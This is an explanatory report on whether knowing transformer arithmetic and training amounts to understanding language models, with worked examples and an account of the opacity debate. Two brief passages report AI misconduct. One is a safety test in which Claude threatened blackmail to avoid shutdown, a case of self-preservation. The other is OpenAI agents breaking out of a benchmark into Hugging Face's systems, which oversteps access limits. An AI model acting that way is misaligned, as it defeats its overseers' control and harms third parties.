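# "Just matrix multiplication" and "just next-token prediction": do these descriptions show that language models are understood?

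## What happens when a language model produces a word?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, for every word or piece of a word on a fixed list, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi run on these models. Researchers and the heads of AI companies often say that nobody, including the developers, understands how the models produce their outputs. A common reply is that people understand them well enough, because a model is "just matrix multiplication" or does "just next-token prediction". The first phrase refers to the arithmetic a model performs every time it runs, and the second refers to the task its developers train it on.

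Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes a complete GPT-style transformer, including how to train it and generate text with it, in under 50 lines of pseudocode, a notation halfway between mathematics and program code. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and later turned into the first ChatGPT, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public and IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) follows the prompt "Should I eat this hot dog?" through it. Newer models are larger and differ in many details, but they go through the same basic steps.

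### From text to numbers

A small program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Phuong and Hutter's example sentence, "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", has 36 units if cut into characters and 7 if cut into words. Using characters makes sequences very long, while using whole words requires an enormous list and still fails on any word missing from it. Developers therefore use a list that combines common words, fragments such as "ing" or "pre" for building rarer words, and single characters, which let the tokenizer spell out anything else. GPT-3's list has 50,257 entries. The list for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a much larger Chinese model, has about 160,000, according to its model card.

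Each token has a number, which is only its place on the list. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), the numbers for "Hello", "world" and the exclamation mark are 7592, 2088 and 999. The model uses a token's number to look up a row in a large table, and it calculates with that row, which is a list of numbers called a vector. In GPT-3, each token's vector has 12,288 numbers. OpenAI never published GPT-3's table, but it did publish GPT-2's. IBM reports that the row for "dog" in that table begins 0.06, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, −0.04 and continues for another 1,595 numbers. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because otherwise the arithmetic that follows would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same.

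After this step the question about the hot dog is a stack of seven vectors, counting one for the question mark.

### Through the layers

The vectors now pass through a series of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Every layer has the same two halves.

The first half is attention, the step that moves information between positions. At the position of "dog", the model multiplies the vector by three different matrices (grids of numbers) to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. It does the same at every other position. It then compares the query at "dog" with the key at each position up to and including "dog", by multiplying the two vectors number by number and summing the products. This gives one score per position, perhaps a high one for "hot" and a low one for "Should". The model divides the scores by a constant, converts them into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the value vectors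 in those proportions. If "hot" had a share of 0.6, six tenths of the mixture at "dog" would come from "hot". In GPT-style models, a mask blocks information from later positions. A layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, side by side (96 in Kimi K3), each with its own matrices.

The second half works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it to four times as many numbers, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix that brings the vector back to 12,288 numbers. The simplest function in common use is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without this nonlinear step, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The GPT models use a smoother variant called GELU, and Kimi K3 uses another variant. After each half,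 the model adds the result to the vector that went in. It also rescales the vectors along the way to keep the numbers in a workable range.

In IBM's account, the vector that starts out representing only "dog" gains context from layer to layer until it represents something like a food mentioned in a casual question. IBM acknowledges that this account is idealized.

The numbers in the matrices and in the token table are the model's weights, which are the same for every user and every prompt. The numbers that the model computes as it processes an input, such as the changing vector at "dog", are its activations, and they vary with the input. GPT-3 produces about 1.2 million activations for each token, counting only the vector that passes from one layer to the next.

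The weights are easy to count too. Each layer of GPT-3 has four 12,288 by 12,288 matrices for attention and two 12,288 by 49,152 matrices for the second half of the layer. That makes about 1.8 billion numbers per layer and 174 billion for all 96 layers. The token table adds another 0.6 billion, which gives the 175 billion "parameters" that people usually quote for GPT-3.

At the end, the model takes the vector at the last position and multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. The software around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, sticks it on the end of the text, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. In IBM's example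 the first pass yields "Not", the second "if", the third "you're", and after seven passes the reply reads "Not if you're serious about that diet". Generation stops when the draw lands on a special token that marks the end of a text. (Real systems store intermediate results, so they do not repeat all the arithmetic on each pass.)

### One pass by hand

A small example of this computation can be checked with a pocket calculator. Suppose a model uses vectors of two numbers instead of 12,288, has a single layer without attention, and has only three tokens in its vocabulary: "Not", "Or" and "The". The vector at the end of the question about the hot dog is (3, 1), and the first matrix has the rows (1, −2) and (−1, 1).

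To multiply the vector by the matrix, one takes each row in turn, multiplies its numbers with those of the vector, and adds up:

- first row: 1 × 3 + (−2) × 1 = 1
- second row: (−1) × 3 + 1 × 1 = −2

The result is (1, −2), and ReLU turns it into (1, 0). The output matrix has one row per token: (2, 0) for "Not", (1, 2) for "Or" and (0, 1) for "The". Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives the scores 2, 1 and 0, which softmax converts into probabilities.

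| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| Or | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The middle column adds up to 11.11, and dividing each entry by that sum gives its probability. A random draw picks "Not" about two times in three. Users can often make the probabilities less even or more even with a setting called temperature. The software divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "Not" rises to 0.87.

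This model has ten weights, four in the first matrix and six in the second. Its activations for this input are 1 and −2 before ReLU, 1 and 0 after ReLU, and the three scores.

### How training sets the weights

The weights in the example are made up. In a real model they start as small random numbers, and training changes them gradually. Training uses existing text, and the correct next token is whichever one comes next in that text. Suppose the question about the hot dog comes from a dieter's blog, which continues "Or should I eat this salad?" The correct token is then "Or", to which the small model gave a probability of only 0.245.

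The loss measures how bad that prediction is. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, here −ln(0.245) = 1.41. If the model had given "Or" a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that gave equal probability to each of GPT-3's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, which is roughly the loss at the start of training. Every position in a text has a next token, and therefore a loss, and the goal of training is to lower the average of these losses.

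The training program adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, it uses calculus to find the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the scores at the end of the network, the slope is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. In the example, the slope is 0.665 for "Not", 0.245 − 1 = −0.755 for "Or", and 0.090 for "The".

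The slope for each weight in the output matrix is the slope for its score multiplied by the activation that the weight acts on. The activations here are (1, 0), so the first weight in each row has the same slope as the score, and the second has a slope of zero because ReLU had set its input to zero. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight for "Or" moves from 1 to 1.076, the one for "Not" from 2 to 1.933, and the one for "The" from 0 to −0.009. Running the example again with these weights raises the probability of "Or" slightly, to 0.271, and lowers the loss to 1.31.

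Real training adjusts the earlier matrices and the token table in the same step, and averages over many tokens before each step. IBM puts GPT-3 at around 100,000 such updates, on a few hundred billion words of text. Recent models get far more training. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, has 0.9 billion weights, and its developers trained it for 600,000 steps of about 8.4 million tokens each, about 5 trillion in all. Most developers also replace the plain rule with a refinement. In 2022, Phuong and Hutter named one called Adam as the usual choice.

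### From base model to assistant

A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it continues text. If a user asks it whether to eat the hot dog, it may well continue the dieter's blog instead of answering. Developers use further training, called post-training, to produce a model that answers questions.

The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model on them much as before, with the same loss. If the example answer starts with "Not", then "Not" is now the correct token, the loss in the small model is −ln(0.665) = 0.41, and gradient descent raises that token's score and lowers the others. Later stages use judgments about whole answers. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one judged better than the other, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement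 learning, the model generates answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so training depends less on predicting existing text. When a program can check the result, as with a sum that has a known solution, developers call the scores verifiable rewards.

The order of post-training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of base models with their post-trained versions, lists the stages for several models whose developers published the intermediate versions. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimization, followed by a final alignment stage. The developers of OLMo 3 post-trained one base model in three ways: for explicit reasoning, for conversation, and,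 in an experimental line, with reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning on examples. Post-training changed the weights of all these models, but they still produce answers one token at a time, through the same kind of layers.

### What people write and what training fills in

People design much of this by hand. Gyges's *Do we understand how neural networks work?* lists how the matrices fit together, the gradient-descent procedure, and the objective, which is the quantity that training pushes up or down. These parts and the training data make up the recipe. Gyges points out that if nobody had written down the designed parts, there would be nothing to run.

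Much of a recipe consists of plain settings. The developers' report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers for the larger of two models. *K2-Horizon* lists 1.1 million training steps, about 20 million tokens per step, and a peak step size of 0.0003 for a model with 7 billion weights. Its developers chose such values partly by experimenting at small scale first.

Nobody writes the weights themselves. The recipe fixes how many there are and what each one multiplies, and gradient descent sets their values. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 with more reinforcement learning. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights, 16 times as many as GPT-3. About 104 billion of them take part in any one computation, because the model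 has a mixture-of-experts design. This means that the second half of a layer exists in many alternative versions, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts and selects 16.

Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model like this one, but the download seldom includes full details of how the model was trained. Of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some smaller projects do publish this information. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights whose developers also released the training code, configurations and data mixtures.

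## Who says that nobody understands these models, who disagrees, and what does each side mean?

Professors, company heads, journalists and an international panel of experts have all said in some form that nobody understands how language models produce their outputs. We can call this the opacity claim. Most people who make it add a qualification such as "fully", "exactly" or "at a precise level", but others sometimes leave out the qualification when they repeat the claim.

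### The opacity claim in context

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, Matt Welsh, a former Harvard computer science professor, wrote in Communications of the ACM that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". He was trying to convince the magazine's readers, mostly computer scientists, that trained models would replace most hand-written programs. In slides for a talk to the ACM, the professional association that publishes the magazine, he called this lack of understanding a "dirty secret". His example was that researchers found out by experiment that language models can reason in written steps ("chain of thought"), which nobody had designed them to do.

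Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts that the insides of these models are opaque and bases his confidence on how the models behave. At an AI summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024, Nick Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him whether OpenAI had solved the problem of seeing what happens inside its models. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman answered. Thompson then asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman replied that nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron either, that there are other ways to understand a system, and that the behavior of these systems was "extremely well characterized". These quotations come from an automatically generated transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Altman had earlier told Harvard Magazine (2024) that people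 can understand the models "in important ways", but that he was not sure they could know what every artificial neuron does, or that this was the right thing to ask.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, is more worried. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand their own creations, and called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He is more careful in the details. When a model summarizes a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He contrasted this with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function.

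In a footnote to the essay, Amodei compares developers to people growing a plant, who choose the species and supply the water and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Developers likewise choose the recipe but poorly understand the resulting mechanisms. He adds that people understand many other systems, including snowflakes, economies and brain development, in principle but not in detail. People also made economies, so that example slightly weakens the case for the word "unprecedented".

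Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from June 2025, brought the claim to a much larger audience. According to the column, AI companies "don't know exactly why or how" their models work, and none of them disputes this. It quotes Amodei's general sentence without the words about a specific or precise level. It grants that engineers know what they are setting in motion and which data they used, and says the mystery is why a model produces one particular output. Some of its evidence is odd, such as ChatGPT's explanation of the problem, which Axios printed after a person at OpenAI confirmed it. Anthropic's statement for the column is better evidence. The company called understanding how AI works "an urgent issue to solve" and said its researchers had made significant progress.

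Academic pioneers of the field have said similar things. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports that Geoffrey Hinton told Wired in 2019, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, that people really do not know how neural networks work. Yoshua Bengio said in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although researchers might get some interesting clues. Bengio's claim is stronger because it is also about the future. Amodei rejects it, and was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in models within five to ten years.

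The claim was still current in 2026. In September, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in the same Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, that leading developers cannot fully control their AI "because they don't fully understand it". The second International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments, is more cautious. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the experts write that how and why models gain abilities and behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". This is a claim about prediction rather than understanding, and "often" allows that developers can sometimes predict these things.

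### The people who disagree

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming and also works in philosophy, answered Welsh in 2023. "We know exactly how deep learning works," she wrote, referring to the training of neural networks with many layers. She called such a network a "number-crunching white box". In her example, a network learns to recognize dogs, and researchers are puzzled that no part of it seems to stand for a wet nose or fur. Hill sees no reason to expect such a part. She accepts that people cannot force the results into familiar concepts, but she does not consider this a gap in their knowledge of how the network works.

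The same year Arlie Coles, a researcher in speech and language AI, objected to press reports that AI researchers do not know what they are building. "We do know what we're building and how it works," she wrote in The American Mind's *Demystifying AI*. She explains neural networks as "number-mappers". If the task is to turn 2 into 4 and 5 into 10 with a single multiplication, a person sees at once that the multiplier is 2, while a training program finds it by repeatedly guessing and adjusting. Coles describes a language model as the same kind of map with billions of numbers and calls it "big autocomplete".

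Coles's example works so well partly because the number that training finds is also an explanation. A multiplier of 2 means that the rule is doubling. In a map with billions of numbers, hardly any single number can be read this way. Coles concedes that neural networks are "not usually interpretable", by which she means that researchers are not sure which real feature of a problem each number corresponds to. She finds this unsurprising, since people decided in advance how many numbers the map should have. But she calls it false that AI builders have *no* understanding of their models. One could read Welsh's sentence as making that claim, but not Amodei's essay.

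Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, responded to the Axios column in *The Black Box Myth* (2025). He wrote that people know how language models work: the models associate words in a vast space of vectors, and people can trace which words are likely to go together. But he also wrote, "We don't know how the neural nets process all that math," and described the way a model infers specific correlations from its training data as opaque. He says that Amodei's sentence about not understanding AI is accurate in context. He objects to the stories that companies and journalists tell about the mystery, and he would rather have companies disclose their training data and design decisions.

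A safety test at Anthropic shows where the two sides differ. A version of Claude, working as an assistant at a fictional company, received emails suggesting that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to blackmail him. Axios reported that Anthropic could not fully explain why. Salvaggio replied that the testers had written a story with only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and that a model produces text to fit the story. He found it unsurprising that 84% of the outputs described blackmail. This is a reasonable explanation of why blackmail was likely, but it would have sounded just as reasonable if the figure had been 20%. It also doesn't explain what happened inside the network in the runs with and without blackmail.

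The linguist Emily Bender, known for comparing language models to "stochastic parrots", argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender 2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, that it was a marketing term from the start, and that "intelligence" is itself ill-defined. One can accept all of this and also accept that nobody understands these models. Whether a machine understands language is also a separate question from whether engineers understand the machine.

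Others dispute the claim that models are opaque by saying that research has solved the problem. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes the episode on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose authors want to stop the development of superhuman AI. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later conceded that it was not true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he had not proofread it.

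Nick Cammarata made a much more serious attempt in October 2026. He worked on interpretability at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, which studies the insides of AI models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which he estimates that close to 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A neuron here is a single number inside a layer, and its poles are the positive and negative directions in which it can respond. Altman welcomed the work, according to Xataka. Nanda called it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly, and he thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose. Even if Cammarata is right, he got his figure by examining what individual neurons in trained networks respond to, and nobody could have derived it from the fact that the model multiplies matrices.

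### Two meanings of "black box"

The model that Hill calls a white box can be the same one that headlines call a black box. In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany asked an audience at a university event which groups fully understand how models like GPT or Claude work. The options included mathematicians, employees of the big laboratories, and Hinton and Bengio. The answer on his slide was that AIs are black boxes and no one fully understands them. Henry, a self-described armchair researcher, recounts in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that he was in the audience and had come to give a short talk arguing that AI is not a black box. He agreed that nobody fully understands the models, but pointed out that the slide combined the claim that people cannot look inside them with the claim that people have not finished working out what they see there.

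People who use a model over the internet can't look inside it, because they can only send and receive text. Harvard Magazine noted that academic researchers have the same problem with ChatGPT. But anyone who has the weights can record every activation in every layer. OpenAI's engineers can do this with their own models, and the public can do it with a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, given enough hardware. Henry says the barrier is access and has nothing to do with the technology.

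Amodei's complaint applies even without that barrier. Anthropic has Claude's weights, and when its researchers look inside, they see, in Amodei's words, "vast matrices of billions of numbers". These perform important cognitive tasks, but how they do so is not obvious. Hill is right that the box is transparent, but, as Amodei says, seeing into it has not been enough to understand how the model works.

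### The argument behind the rebuttal

When people answer the opacity claim with "it's just matrix multiplication" or "it just predicts the next token", they rarely spell out the reasoning. The full argument would be something like this:

1. People know which operations a language model performs and what objective its developers train it on.
2. Whoever knows a system's operations and its objective knows how the system works.
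3. Therefore, people know how language models work.

We can call this argument the reductive rebuttal. None of the critics above states it in exactly this form. Coles comes closest, describing the core idea as mapping numbers and the task as predicting the next word.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is true, since people designed the operations and chose the objectives, including those of post-training. Amodei and Axios both explicitly grant this premise, so it is not an objection to their view. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on whether the second premise is true.

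Knowing a language model's operations and training objective is not enough to explain why it writes well. Before training, GPT-3 had random weights and would have produced gibberish, but the trained model wrote fluent paragraphs. Both versions multiply matrices of the same sizes in the same order, and both have the same objective. The difference lies in the values of the weights, which neither "just matrix multiplication" nor "just next-token prediction" covers.

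A defender could answer that "how the system works" was never meant to include that difference, and refers only to how a model computes a token and how training adjusts the weights. The second premise is then true, but Amodei can agree that people know how language models work in this sense and still say that nobody knows why Claude chose a certain word. The argument refutes the opacity claim only if "how it works" has this narrow meaning in the second premise and a broader one in the conclusion.

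### Five things one might understand

The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate five things that "how it works" can mean. The first is the arithmetic that turns a prompt into probabilities. The second is the training procedure, which includes the data, the objective and gradient descent. The third is the learned algorithm, which is the procedure that the trained weights carry out, such as the steps by which a model gets from a question about a hot dog to a joke about a diet. The fourth is why training produces that algorithm rather than another. The fifth is what the model will do on a prompt that nobody has tried.

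*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as an example of full understanding. Its engineers could have said what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. By that standard, people fully understand a language model's arithmetic and training procedure, but little else about it.

| What one might understand | How far people understand it | Who says that people understand it | Who says that they do not, or only in part |
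|---|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic | Fully | Hill, Coles, Salvaggio | Nobody |
| The training procedure | Fully for the developers, partly for outsiders | Hill, Coles, Amodei, Axios | Salvaggio, on outsiders |
| The learned algorithm | Partly | Cammarata, for most neurons | Welsh, Altman, Amodei, Axios, Henry, Coles, Salvaggio |
| Why training produces that algorithm | Hardly at all | Nobody | Amodei, Salvaggio |
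| What the model will do next | Partly | Altman, for behavior in general; Salvaggio, for broad tendencies | Amodei, Axios, the experts in Computer Weekly |

Coles and Salvaggio appear on both sides of the table because each claims to know the arithmetic but admits not knowing the learned algorithm. Amodei is also on both sides. These three hardly disagree on the third row, although their headlines suggest they do. Hill is missing from that row because she questions whether what people are looking for exists in the form they expect. Bender is not in the table because her argument is about what the machines are.

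The fourth row is the least understood. Salvaggio quotes an interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why models become intelligent when developers use more computing power and data. Amodei said there was still no satisfying explanation. Salvaggio objects to the premise because he does not think the models have become intelligent, but he does not explain why training arrives at one set of weights and not another.

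Altman and Amodei really do disagree on the last row. Altman called the behavior of his models extremely well characterized, and he had a point about ordinary use, because hundreds of millions of people were using them and mostly got what they expected. Amodei denies that developers can meaningfully predict the harmful behaviors they worry about most. He points to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and says that the only way to discover one is to try it out. Later events fit his view better. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a benchmark test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which Henry calls a real failure and not a thought experiment. These models were much newer than the ones Altman was describing, but a developer's knowledge of typical behavior evidently does not extend to everything a model might do.

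### The redescription fallacy and its counterpart

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) describe a similar mistake in the debate about whether language models have mental capacities. They call it the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a system cannot do something only because it can be described in simpler, less flattering terms. One example is the argument that a language model cannot have some mental capacity because it only performs linear algebra or only predicts the next token.

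Millière and Buckner compare this argument to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The description is true, but hammers and strings in the right arrangement do produce harmony. The same reasoning would show that brains cannot think, since brain activity can be described as a collection of neurons firing. Millière and Buckner allow that such an argument can succeed if the critic adds evidence that a system of this kind is incapable of the thing in question. Exposing the fallacy also doesn't show that a model *has* the capacity. They say researchers need experiments on the behavior and inner workings of trained models to show that, because the architecture, objective, size and training data are often not enough to settle the question.

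The redescription fallacy is about what a system can do. The reductive rebuttal is a similar argument about what people know: the model consists of matrix multiplications, people understand matrix multiplication, so people understand the model. The piano example applies here too. Someone who knows that hammers strike strings knows how a piano makes a sound, but may not know why one chord sounds tense and the next resolved.

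The two mistakes are independent. Salvaggio, for instance, firmly denies that language models reason about ethics but grants that nobody knows how the network processes the numbers. Someone else could believe that a model reasons and that people understand exactly how it does so.

*Beyond Pattern Matching*, a philosophical paper on language models, explains why understanding a system's parts may not be enough to understand the whole. It uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Understanding one level is not enough to understand the others. A language model's task in training is to predict the next token, and its machinery is hardware that multiplies matrices. People understand both well, but the algorithm can still be obscure. Scott Alexander makes a related complaint in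 *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, where he calls the emphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels".

As with the original fallacy, extra evidence can justify the inference. For the model with ten weights and three tokens, anyone with a pocket calculator can work out which inputs favor "Not" and which favor "Or", and then little is left to understand. The reductive rebuttal would succeed for large models if a person who had every weight and could follow every multiplication had nothing further to find out.

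## Does knowing every multiplication reveal the algorithm?

Matrix multiplication makes up nearly all of a language model's arithmetic, but "just matrix multiplication" is not literally true. A network that only multiplied its input by one weight matrix after another could do no more than a network with a single matrix, so it could not even compute whether two bits differ.

### What happens without the steps in between

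The small model that chooses between "Not", "Or" and "The" is enough to show this. Its first matrix has the rows (1, −2) and (−1, 1), and its output matrix has the rows (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 1). If we delete the ReLU step between them, the vector (3, 1) becomes (1, −2) and then the scores 2, −3 and −2. But a single matrix with the rows (2, −4), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1) gives the same scores directly from (3, 1):

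- "Not": 2 × 3 + (−4) × 1 = 2
- "Or": (−1) × 3 + 0 × 1 = −3
- "The": (−1) × 3 + 1 × 1 = −2

Each row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the rows of the first matrix, with weights taken from the corresponding row of the output matrix. The output row for "Or" is (1, 2), so the combined row is 1 × (1, −2) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (−1, 0). If A is the first matrix, B the output matrix and x the input, then B(Ax) = (BA)x, where BA is a single matrix. This holds for every input, because both sides add up the same products in a different order. Any number of further matrices can be combined into one in the same way.

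A single matrix can compute only linear functions, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Exclusive-or is a simple function that isn't linear. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum that returns 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give each input a weight of 1, so it returns 2 for (1, 1) instead of 0. Adding a constant or a cutoff doesn't help. With any weights and any constant, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both above a cutoff, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) can't both be below it.

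A network with one ReLU step solves the problem. The first matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), subtracts each input from the other. ReLU replaces any negative difference with zero, and the last matrix adds the two results.

| Inputs | After the first matrix | After ReLU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

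The network uses ReLU to compute the absolute value of the difference between its inputs. Without ReLU, the two differences would always cancel out, and the network would return 0 for every input.

In the second half of each transformer layer, a function such as ReLU or GELU provides the nonlinearity. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) identifies softmax as the only nonlinear step in an attention head. Strictly speaking, the matrix multiplication of queries by keys is also nonlinear. Both factors are computed from the input, and neither is a fixed matrix of weights, so doubling the input quadruples their product.

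A defender of the slogan can easily correct it to "just arithmetic". Every language model in this report does nothing but add, multiply, divide, raise e to a power and check whether numbers are below zero. Weather forecasting programs and video games also do only arithmetic, so knowing this doesn't help anyone tell the three kinds of program apart.

### Task, algorithm and machinery

Marr's distinction between task, algorithm and machinery helps to explain why. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels. For a sum such as 36 + 59, the task is to find the total of two numbers. The algorithm is the way of writing the numbers and the steps that lead to the answer. One person might add the columns from right to left and carry the one. Another might add 60 to 36 and take away 1, and a child might start at 36 and count up 59 steps. The machinery is the pencil, the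 abacus or the transistors.

All three methods solve the same task with the same pencil, and column addition also works on an abacus. So someone who knows the task and has examined the pencil still doesn't know which method the person used. The levels do constrain each other somewhat, since counting is too slow for adding two seven-digit numbers with a pencil. But "just arithmetic" describes a language model's implementation, and many algorithms fit that description.

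Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the most direct demonstration for transformers. Their compiler, Tracr, translates code that people can read into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The code is written in RASP, a small language whose instructions roughly correspond to what attention heads and the second halves of layers can do.

One of these programs computes, at every position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Given "xacx", the model first marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Each of the model's vectors has 14 numbers, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

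Another program sorts numbers. Given 7, 2, 5, an attention head and the step after it count how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0 and 1. A second attention head moves each number to the position given by its count, producing 2, 5, 7. Lindner and colleagues also compiled a program that checks whether the parentheses in a text match.

"Matrix multiplication with softmax and ReLU in between" describes all of these models equally well. One counts letters and another sorts numbers because their weights differ. Anyone who runs Tracr knows what the weights do because a person first wrote the program that was compiled into them. Lindner and colleagues concede that their models are not necessarily realistic, although training could in principle produce such weights. They built Tracr so that researchers could check their interpretations of a model against a known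 program, which they usually can't do with a trained model.

### A transformer that adds by rotation

In a few small cases, researchers have recovered the algorithm from a model's trained weights. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its tokens are the numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, after which it has to predict the sum. The researchers trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, going through them 40,000 times, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late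 jump, which researchers call grokking, means that the model had found a method that works for pairs outside its training data.

The researchers knew every detail of the model's architecture and arithmetic. It used vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It still took them considerable work to discover that the model added numbers using trigonometry.

The idea is to place the numbers around a circle. With 113 evenly spaced numbers, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. Adding the angles gives 477.9 degrees. A full turn leads back to the same point, so this is the same as 117.9 degrees, the position of 37, which is 150 minus 113.

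The model has no angles to add, however. Its token table gives it the cosine and the sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle. It gets from these to the coordinates of the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 100, the cosine is 0.750 and the sine is −0.662. For 50, they are −0.935 and 0.354. The identities give 0.750 × (−0.935) − (−0.662) × 0.354 = −0.47 for the cosine of the sum and (−0.662) × (−0.935) + 0.750 × 0.354 = 0.88 for the sine. These are the coordinates of 37. The model then compares this point with the position C of each possible answer by computing cos(A + B − C), also using an identity. The result is 1 if the positions are the same and less than 1 otherwise.

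With this circle alone, the model could easily go wrong, because the neighboring answer 38 would get a score of 0.998. The trained model uses five other circles instead. On these, consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart, and the model adds up the scores from all five. If every circle counts equally, which is only roughly true of the real model, the scores for 100 + 50 look like this:

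| Answer | Circle 14 | Circle 35 | Circle 41 | Circle 42 | Circle 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On circle 14, the wrong answer 45 lies right beside 37 and gets almost the same score. Circles 35 and 52 rule it out.

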